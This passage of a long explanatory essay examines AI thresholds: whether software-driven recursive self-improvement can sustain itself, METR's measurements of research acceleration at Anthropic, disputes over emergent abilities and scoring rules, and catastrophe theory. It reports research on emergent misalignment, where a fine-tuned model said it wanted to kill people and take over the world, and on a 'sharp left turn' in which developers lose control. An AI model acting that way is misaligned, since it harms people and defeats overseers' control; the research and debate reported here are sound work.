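AI researchers learn by training models and seeing what happens, which takes chips. In the past the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell from historical data how much of the progress came from each. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, illustrate why this matters with growth rates for an AI laboratory of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. They give computing power two thirds of the weight in producing research and labour one third, so inputs grow at about 1.15. Dividing the growth in efficiency by this gives an r of 0.96. But if the supply of chips stops growing and AI can only add to labour, the effective returns fall to a third of that, about 0.32.

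Forethought mainly replies that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size without new chips. On this view the two thirds are not lost, because efficiency gains increase the effective supply of computing power as well as labour. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

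The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to be as large as the best current models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour replaces computing power easily, so an explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it labour can hardly replace computing power, so extra researchers would add little without more chips. The data on computing power and wages were too limited to favour either model.

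A related problem is that progress in algorithms has mostly helped large training runs, as recent work shows, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In their extreme case, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more chips.

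Training the largest models often takes months, which also limits how fast each generation can follow the last. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent one. A laboratory whose training became 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to cut the training run to a third of its length and the rest to train a larger model. That works as long as efficiency keeps improving, which is disputed.

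In practice the stock of chips will probably grow. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop. The economic loops can push the total past the threshold even if software alone would fall short. But factories and power stations take years to build, so an acceleration that depends on them would give people more warning.

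### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that AI does all the research, and estimate the current strength of the loop. They multiply three responses: how much software efficiency rises with more research, how much research rises with more capable AI, and how much AI capability rises with more efficient software. The product is the loop gain, and its threshold is 1, as it was for Arctic sea ice. If AI did all the research on fixed chips, the gain would equal r. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion when r is below 1, and an explosion is possible without it because the gain can exceed 1 while people still do some of the work.

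They set the first response at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that scale. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

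The best evidence on how much AI adds comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of how much AI helped engineers in general were not conclusively above zero. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If AI added nothing at the start, this works out to 9% per point and a loop gain of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true loop gain was probably lower. They also expect it to rise, since newer models help researchers far more than early ones did. They conclude that the loop wasn't strong enough to sustain itself over those two years, which doesn't rule out that it soon will be.

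Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures that the laboratories have published of how far AI has automated their research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In comparisons of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

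None of these is a measure of r or the loop gain. The hundredfold rise is in OpenAI's spending, and shows that the company finds AI coding useful but not how much research that coding produces. Lines of code measure only part of researchers' work. If coding took up a third of researchers' time and AI made it instant, research would go only one and a half times as fast, however many lines the engineers merged. METR (2026) made a similar complaint in May about Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a staff survey. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

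### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the speed-up doesn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

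METR also lists reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on research as a whole. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of what METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap".

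In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the gain needed to put the loop at its threshold, since a requirement that doubles every 4.5 points grows nearly twelvefold over 16 points. But the model is newer than Opus 4.8 and presumably scores higher, so the required gain would be larger, about 22-fold if the model scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and individual gains don't equal the gain for the whole company.

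The doubled pace is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. A loop with a steady gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the rate at which new staff and chips alone would improve software, then holds it there. A gain above 1 would keep raising the pace even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, but METR's data come from a company that was adding both. It saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this, and the analysis isn't public.

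Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic chose that threshold, and crossing it doesn't require a loop gain of 1.

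### The comparison with a chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, has compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. If k is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if k is above 1 it grows until something stops it. The comparison explains well why a small change can matter so much, since the reaction dies away in a reactor at k = 0.99 but grows in one made of the same materials at k = 1.01.

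The loop gain, or r in the special case of full automation and fixed chips, corresponds to k. Physicists can measure k while it is still safely below 1 by placing a steady source of neutrons in the reactor and counting how much the reaction multiplies them. The factor is 1/(1 − k). The count climbs steeply as k approaches 1, and physicists can work out in advance how much more fuel would make the reaction sustain itself. The speed-up that METR measured is the closest equivalent to this count, and a doubling would correspond to a gain of 0.5.

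The reading is much less reliable for AI. The staff and chips, which correspond to the neutron source, are growing at changing rates, and the speed-up may not have levelled off. METR's index also reflects growth in training compute, so its doubling is not due to software progress alone. Cunningham and colleagues could calculate a gain of 0.56 only by using a survey they distrust, and they say there is almost no direct evidence of how research effort responds to capability.

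The next generation of AI also does not have to behave like the last. Neutrons are identical, so a reactor's k stays the same unless the temperature, the fuel or the control rods change. Each new AI model may be able to do research tasks that its predecessor couldn't, which raises the gain, while the easiest improvements run out, which lowers it. A gain of 0.5 measured today is therefore a weaker guide to next year's gain than a reactor's k would be to its future value. Laboratories do have something like control rods, because they decide how much computing power to give to automated researchers.

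How far r exceeds 1 matters in both cases. If r were 1.07, the value Tadepalli estimates for efficiency, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. At r = 3, an example Forethought uses, each would take 37% less, so if the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### The five questions

The quantity that changes is easy to name. Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given performance, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's basic language score fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. However, efficiency itself doesn't settle into a new state at the threshold. What changes is the behaviour of its growth rate, g. The two equations at the start of this section imply:

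$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) g^2$$

When r is below 1, g falls towards zero; when r is above 1, g rises without limit; and when r is exactly 1, g stays where it is. Zero growth is the only resting point on either side of the threshold, and it changes from stable to unstable at r = 1. This makes r = 1 a bifurcation by the definition in the first section, and the self-sustaining feedback makes it a tipping point. But the system has no second stable state, so there is no barrier between stable states for a shock to push it over. There is also no hysteresis, because growth starts to slow as soon as r drops back below 1, although the software keeps the efficiency it has gained.

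The driver is the share of research that AI can do, which has risen quickly. The feedback is that better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. The threshold is a known value of r, but estimates of r fall on both sides of it, so it is unclear which side the world is on now, or will be on when AI can do most of the research. For the Atlantic circulation, by contrast, the threshold itself is unknown.

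The simplest null model is steady exponential growth, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests something close to it. The paper fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. The curves include a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

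That counts against the straight line, but a new training method can raise the pace once without any feedback loop. A fairer null model would be a line with a single bend, where progress speeds up once and then continues steadily. Near the threshold, a feedback loop would be hard to distinguish from this bent line. The third doubling takes 6% less time than the first at r = 1.05, and 8% more at r = 0.95. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in any current measure of progress.

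### Why an explosion may end early

Even a correct measurement of r above 1 would describe only the present. Forethought notes that r has to reach zero as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Nobody knows where that limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes it lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI able to automate the research, which would allow some 20 to 53 doublings.

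If r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 after each doubling, the doublings get shorter until the fifth and sixth, which take about three quarters as long as the first. Then they lengthen again. The first ten take 8.6 times as long as the first one, compared with 6.3 times if r had stayed at 1.2. An observer in the first half of this period would see real, self-sustaining acceleration, but a forecast that extended it would be badly wrong.

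Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and describe how one could happen well before any physical limit. Suppose running an AI model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI research can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would only roughly halve the total computing power needed. The other process then becomes the bottleneck, and the acceleration stops until AI learns to improve that too. Spurts are most likely in tasks where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster.

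Forethought also considers how people might respond. If rapid progress frightens governments into slowing it and slow progress makes them relax, growth could hover near the threshold, as infections did when countries imposed and lifted COVID-19 lockdowns. Jedlička thinks accounts of AI catastrophe leave out this backlash. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though opposing data centres would do little to slow a software-driven intelligence explosion.

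### From fast progress to catastrophe

A threshold in r doesn't separate safe from unsafe. If the software's efficiency doubled in the first month after full automation and r were 0.7, later doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would keep slowing, but the software would still be about 30 times as efficient within a year. Forethought estimates that this gain is perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best systems from software, chips and spending combined, but it would happen to AI that could already do a researcher's job.

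An r above 1 would lead to catastrophe only if several other conditions also held. The loop needs just the abilities that improve AI software, and Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in easily checked fields such as mathematics and programming is more likely in the near term than a broad one. To endanger humanity, the abilities would have to extend to areas such as strategy, persuasion or weapons. The systems would also have to pursue goals that conflict with people's, or serve people who intend harm, and those in charge would have to fail to stop them. These premises are not part of the equation and are supported by separate arguments. A fast loop would leave less time to respond, since safeguards that took years to design might face several new generations of AI within months. It could also give one company or country a large lead over the rest.

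Cunningham and colleagues cite forecasts that bear on parts of this. In a 2025 METR study, forecasters estimated the chance that computing power, adjusted for software gains, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among AI experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI that builds its successor doesn't produce an acceleration if r is well below 1.

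Kopp and colleagues ask whether anyone would act differently on learning that a threshold was near, and of the AI thresholds considered so far, this one comes closest to passing that test. Most proposals for regulating AI would track chips or require safety tests for models trained above a certain amount of computing power. If software progress fades when the supply of chips stops growing, such rules can still work. But if the software loop can sustain itself, a company could go from a manageable system to a dangerous one without buying more chips, and regulators would need to watch the pace of research inside the company instead.

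Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress, disclose it to trusted outsiders, and agree not to exceed some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times, unless they have taken specific precautions. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do part of this. It also shows why self-reporting may not be enough. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

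## Sudden jumps in what models can do

An intelligence explosion would speed up AI progress as a whole. A separate claim is that particular abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, even if overall progress is steady. Researchers have tested this claim more directly than any other claim about AI thresholds, because they can give the same test to small and large models and compare the results. Whether they find a jump often depends on how they score the test.

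### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, scores stay close to what random guessing would get until the models reach a "critical threshold" of size, then climb well above that level. The paper also calls this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as water freezing.

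OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but scores jumped at 13 billion. Scores on sums with four or five digits didn't jump until 175 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had proposed.

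Wei and colleagues stress that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tests that much larger models had failed, perhaps because Google trained it on better data. A method of teaching models to follow instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour with 11 billion, and then with 1.3 billion.

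In the first section's terms, model size is the driver and the test score is the state variable. But Wei and colleagues describe a threshold, not a tipping point. They propose no feedback that would sustain the change, and each point on their graphs is a separate model, so no single system moves from one state to another as a lake does. Such a threshold would still matter for safety, because a developer who tested a small model and found it harmless could be wrong about a larger one.

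### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument of this kind in writing on AI risk comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which some team's AI starts to perform well far outside the situations it was trained on and masters fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects that the training that made the AI obedient will not carry over in the same way, so developers who thought they had a safe system will lose control of it.

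His main evidence is human evolution, not benchmark scores. Natural selection favoured apes that reproduced, which gave them hunger and a sex drive. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but kept the drives and invented condoms. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) cites later posts on the sharp left turn to explain why emergent abilities worry safety researchers. With either a sharp left turn or emergent abilities, tests on weaker systems would give false comfort about stronger ones.

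Soares borrows from the mathematics of tipping when he writes that capabilities form "something like an attractor well". He argues that many kinds of training teach systems the same lessons about how to think accurately, so they tend to move towards general competence, while nothing comparable moves their goals towards what people want. This is a claim about stable states, like the valleys in the cubic model, but he names no quantity that would measure how far a system has moved towards one.

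For human evolution, he does name some quantities, including airspeed and cargo capacity, in which people far exceed other animals. But people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they flew, so a graph of airspeed would show the jump far too late. That delay supports an objection he mentions himself, that culture may explain human success better than any sudden change in the brain.

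Soares also responds to the objection that nobody could prove him wrong. He says a better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and AI that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might too, though he can't say in advance which levels. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to how much autonomy or supervision each side expects AI to have. Developers could at least vary autonomy and supervision in experiments.

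### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute many of the reported jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all of them right. If the chance of getting each step right is p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
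|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.12% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

Accuracy per step rises gradually from row to row, but in the last column the ability seems to appear suddenly. Using too few test questions makes the jump look even more sudden. A model that completes the task 0.12% of the time will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that can't do it at all.

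Their full model links this to size. N is the number of parameters, L is the number of steps, and c and α are constants, with α negative:

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}} \qquad\qquad \text{chance of completing the task} = p^{L}$$

In this mathematical model, a longer task shifts the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper, provided size is on a logarithmic scale, as it is in most of these graphs. With α at −0.5, for example, a model has to be 900 times as large to have the same chance of success on a 30-step task as on a single step. A forecaster who knew how accuracy per step was improving could therefore have predicted the jump. The forecast would be rough, because it assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false for real models.

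### Testing the explanation

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. It used four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers got credit, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many changes it would take to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

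They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two of its 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The 92% figure would mean little if nearly all the tests used those two rules, but their next step provides better evidence. When they rescored tests on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

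Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps would appear by chance among so many combinations of test, scoring rule and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but the figures they multiply come to about 88,000, which is still a large number.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports experiments that created jumps on purpose. When small networks were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the score counted only images with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The same thing happened when networks got credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced every jump in language models.

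The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that Schaeffer said people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable capabilities "to bed". The paper is more cautious, stating that large models may still have emergent abilities and that the researchers couldn't run some of the models for which the most prominent claims of emergence were made, including PaLM.

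### What the explanation leaves out

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that larger models assigned higher probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to produce a long answer.

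Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading is all-or-nothing too, since a tiny change in probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one. That is true of a single question, but the average over hundreds of varied questions should still rise gradually unless many flip at about the same model size. The grading rule alone therefore doesn't explain a jump in the average. The explanation also doesn't help much with forecasting a test like Word in Context, because nobody knows what its "steps" are. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

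Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), conclude that abilities appear when a model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text, reaches "a certain tipping point", and that the tipping point remains under continuous scoring. They use "tipping point" loosely, since a threshold in the loss involves no feedback. But it is sensible to explain abilities by loss instead of model size, because then it is less surprising that a well-trained small model can beat a larger one.

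Other critics doubt that there are many separate abilities to explain. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models simply get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. It also points out that some researchers call any ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

The dispute is still open as of October 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scale, and their suddenness as contested. The evidence that the jumps come from the scoring method is strongest on arithmetic, where researchers can score the same answers in two ways, and weaker on multiple-choice tests.

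A smooth measure can also hide a change, according to *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026). Across eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss followed a single smooth curve almost perfectly. But the paper reports a transition in how capabilities relate to one another, which neither the loss nor any single benchmark would reveal. Eight models are few, and there are so many relationships between capabilities to examine that an apparent transition could arise by chance. Correctly predicting where the transition will fall in a new family of models would be much more convincing.

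### Sudden changes during training

Scores can also jump while a single model is training, which is closer to tipping because one system changes over time. Truong (2026) summarises the best-known case, grokking, in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks memorised the training examples and then, long afterwards, abruptly learned to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that this jump coincides with the appearance of a particular structure inside the network. The cubic model also changes quickly after a long wait when it is just past its threshold, but the resemblance doesn't show that grokking works the same way.

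A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on code with security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model wrote that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

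Turner and colleagues then looked for the moment of change in a simplified version of the experiment, where training alters only a small add-on to the model. They tracked the add-on's direction of movement by comparing its position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The result is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses completely, so a spike marks a sharp turn. This measure doesn't depend on how anyone grades the model's answers. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

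In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked whether the turn predicts the bad behaviour. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Every 25 steps, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted how many were misaligned. The measure of the turn spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

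This back-and-forth training also tests for hysteresis, a lasting effect of the model's history. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and further risky advice then had little effect, which suggested hysteresis. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the third phase. The apparent hysteresis came largely from the difference in answer length.

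Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for something like an alternative stable state. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well but end up better behaved, and found no strong examples. They could also predict a model's alignment scores after the narrow training from its internal activity beforehand, which makes the change look less unexpected.

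Internal measures can mislead too. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports sharp jumps in a quantity meant to track phase transitions, but traces them to the final step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, not to a change in the model's internal geometry. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of scoring rules, uses continuous internal measurements, and still reports discontinuities.

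### Fixing the measure in advance

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows how much the measured misalignment rate depends on the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues' best-known result was a rate of 20% on eight questions that they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, compared with 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen beforehand.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and tested 12 open models, each trained once on insecure code and once on secure code for comparison. Only two models became misaligned in both of their repeat runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, which they say suggests a threshold in size. Two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and a third model above 200 billion, an earlier version of one of the two, showed the effect in only one run. Susceptibility that rises gradually with size would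 fit the results about as well.

Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence about timing is more useful. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no detectable misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. This threshold passes the test Kopp and colleagues proposed, because a developer who knew it was near would stop training. But they define the safe point as the last one at which the model shows no statistically significant difference from the comparison model. Testing with more prompts could reveal smaller differences and move the safe point earlier, even though the model behaved exactly as before.

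Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the data can often find a jump or make one disappear. A fair test of a threshold therefore has to fix the quantity, the scoring rule and the number of questions in advance. It also has to fix which model sizes or training steps to sample, because a gradual rise between two widely spaced points looks like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues say the best measure arguably depends on what people care about. For some harms, people care only about complete success. A cyberattack that needs 30 correct steps does nothing if the attacker gets 27 right, so the all-or-nothing column of the table describes the danger better than accuracy per step does. The smooth measure is better for harms such as fraud, where a fraudster who sends 30 messages still gets most of the money if 27 are convincing.

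An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 16 attempts at 90% accuracy per step, compared with about 560 attempts at 80%. Attacks therefore become dangerous at a lower accuracy than a single-attempt score would suggest, unless failed attempts alert the defenders.

For harms like cyberattacks, evaluators should therefore choose both measures before testing, using complete success to judge the current danger and accuracy per step to anticipate future danger. A model that fails the 30-step task 96% of the time may look safe, but if its error rate per step halves, it will succeed about one time in five.

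## Bifurcation equations for AI and the precedent of catastrophe theory

The jumps in the last section could appear or vanish with the choice of score. An alternative is to start from equations and derive the jump, as three preprints on AI do. Mathematicians tried something similar in the 1970s with catastrophe theory, which Kasirzadeh considered too technical for her paper. They used a small family of equations to explain sudden changes in things as different as ships and wars. The mathematics was sound, but most other scientists soon stopped taking the theory seriously.

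### Seven kinds of jump

The mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle at the lowest point nearby and, like the cubic model, jump when a driver removes the valley they are in. He found that with up to four drivers, only seven kinds of jump keep their form when the landscape changes slightly (*Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, 2008). The cubic model has the simplest kind, the fold. The next simplest, the cusp, needs two drivers. Hassler Whitney had already found both in 1955, so *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) suggests that Whitney was the theory's real discoverer.

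Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, coined the name "catastrophe theory" and did as much as Thom to publicise it. A catastrophe in this sense is any sudden jump, harmful or not. The theorem seemed to let scientists classify a jump without knowing the equations behind it. If only two drivers matter, the jump should be a fold or a cusp. In a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, Zeeman suggested that the theory could provide a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences, and that its most important uses might be in biology and social science.

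The theorem applies only to systems that minimise some quantity and settle so quickly that the time they spend moving doesn't matter. It describes a system only near the jump, and it treats two landscapes as the same if smoothly stretching and bending the axes turns one into the other. It therefore gives the shape of a jump, but not the value of the driver at which the jump happens.

### A cusp for a prison

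Zeeman's papers, listed in the London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive*, cover subjects including the stability of ships and the effect of alcohol on people's judgement of speed. He also modelled stock-market crashes. Hall, Harrison and colleagues (1976), including Zeeman, applied catastrophe theory to prison disturbances.

Suppose a prison governor wants to build a cusp model of her own prison. The equation is the cubic from the first section with a second driver, b:

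$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h + bx - x^3$$

She lets x be the level of disorder relative to a middling level, h the prisoners' grievances, and b the hostility between prisoners and staff. Catastrophe theorists call h the normal factor and b the splitting factor. The table shows how disorder changes at different levels of hostility as grievances slowly rise and then fall.

| Hostility b | Grievances h at which disorder erupts | Size of the jump in disorder | Grievances h at which calm returns |
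|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | No eruption | None | Calm returns gradually |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 1.2 | −0.136 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 1.7 | −0.385 |
| 2 | 1.089 | 2.4 | −1.089 |

The model predicts that a hostile prison will stay quiet for longer as grievances build, then erupt more violently, and calm down only when grievances fall far below the level that set off the trouble. It also predicts that weeks of moderate disorder will be rare in a hostile prison. Two prisons that start out almost identical can end up with very different levels of disorder if hostility grows in both.

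To test these predictions, the governor has to put numbers on grievances and hostility. She could count written complaints and punishments, but she would have to decide how many complaints equal one hunger strike, and what level counts as zero. If she chooses the weights after seeing when the riots happened, she can probably line up the riots with the edges of the cusp. Thom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it allows any smooth stretching of the axes. The model can fail the test only if she fixes the weights using one set of records and then predicts riots in another.

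### The criticism and the defence

In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications of catastrophe theory in *Nature*. The same year, *Science* ran an article on the controversy titled "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) uses Isnard and Zeeman's model of war as its example and argues that the catastrophes in many such models only restate that discontinuities exist. A modeller notices that countries go to war suddenly, picks a cusp because it has a jump, and then offers the jump as the explanation.

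This criticism is hard to answer if the model gets only the suddenness right, but it is weaker if the model also predicts something the modeller didn't put in, such as how far grievances must fall before a prison calms down.

In 1980 Oliva and Capdeville replied that the critics were rejecting what was useful in catastrophe theory along with what was wrong. Rosser largely agrees. He accepts that the theory's promoters exaggerated and that some applications were inappropriate, but he thinks the reaction went too far. In the decade to 2003, hardly any article in a leading economics journal mentioned the theory, and one economist who used it did so without naming it. Rosser finds it telling that the theory's standing fell much less among mathematicians, where it had never risen so high. This is weak support for his view, since the critics were mainly attacking the applications.

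A better defence is that the theory can still clear up confusion in fields where scientists understand the mechanism. *Cusps and butterflies* (2015), on coral reefs and rocky shores, explains that ecologists tend to treat smooth shifts and sudden jumps as rival accounts, although one model can produce both. In the prison example, the level of hostility determines whether the change is smooth or sudden.

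Börner and Dijkstra worry that tipping theory could end up like catastrophe theory. The AI preprints give some idea of how likely that is.

### A random driver and rare disasters

Of the three preprints, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) is the closest to the work of the 1970s and takes the fold directly from catastrophe theory. The state variable x is some attribute of an AI system, such as how far its goals have drifted from what people intended. Perrier does not specify the driver, α, which might be computing power, the strength of attacks on the system or how independently it acts.

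Below a critical value of α, the system stays safe and causes no loss, but above it x jumps and the losses can be enormous. Perrier argues that, because α fluctuates at random, the chance of a very large loss is effectively the chance that α crosses the threshold.

Part of this is true by definition. If there is no loss below the threshold, every large loss requires a crossing. The other part, that a crossing brings a large loss, depends on how far x moves, and Perrier's working example doesn't support it. The example uses this landscape, with its threshold at α = 0:

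$$V(x) = x^3 - \alpha x$$

When α is negative, this landscape slopes the same way everywhere, so it has no valley and therefore no safe state. When α is positive, a valley appears at x = √(α/3). Perrier describes the reverse, with a safe state that exists below the threshold and vanishes above it.

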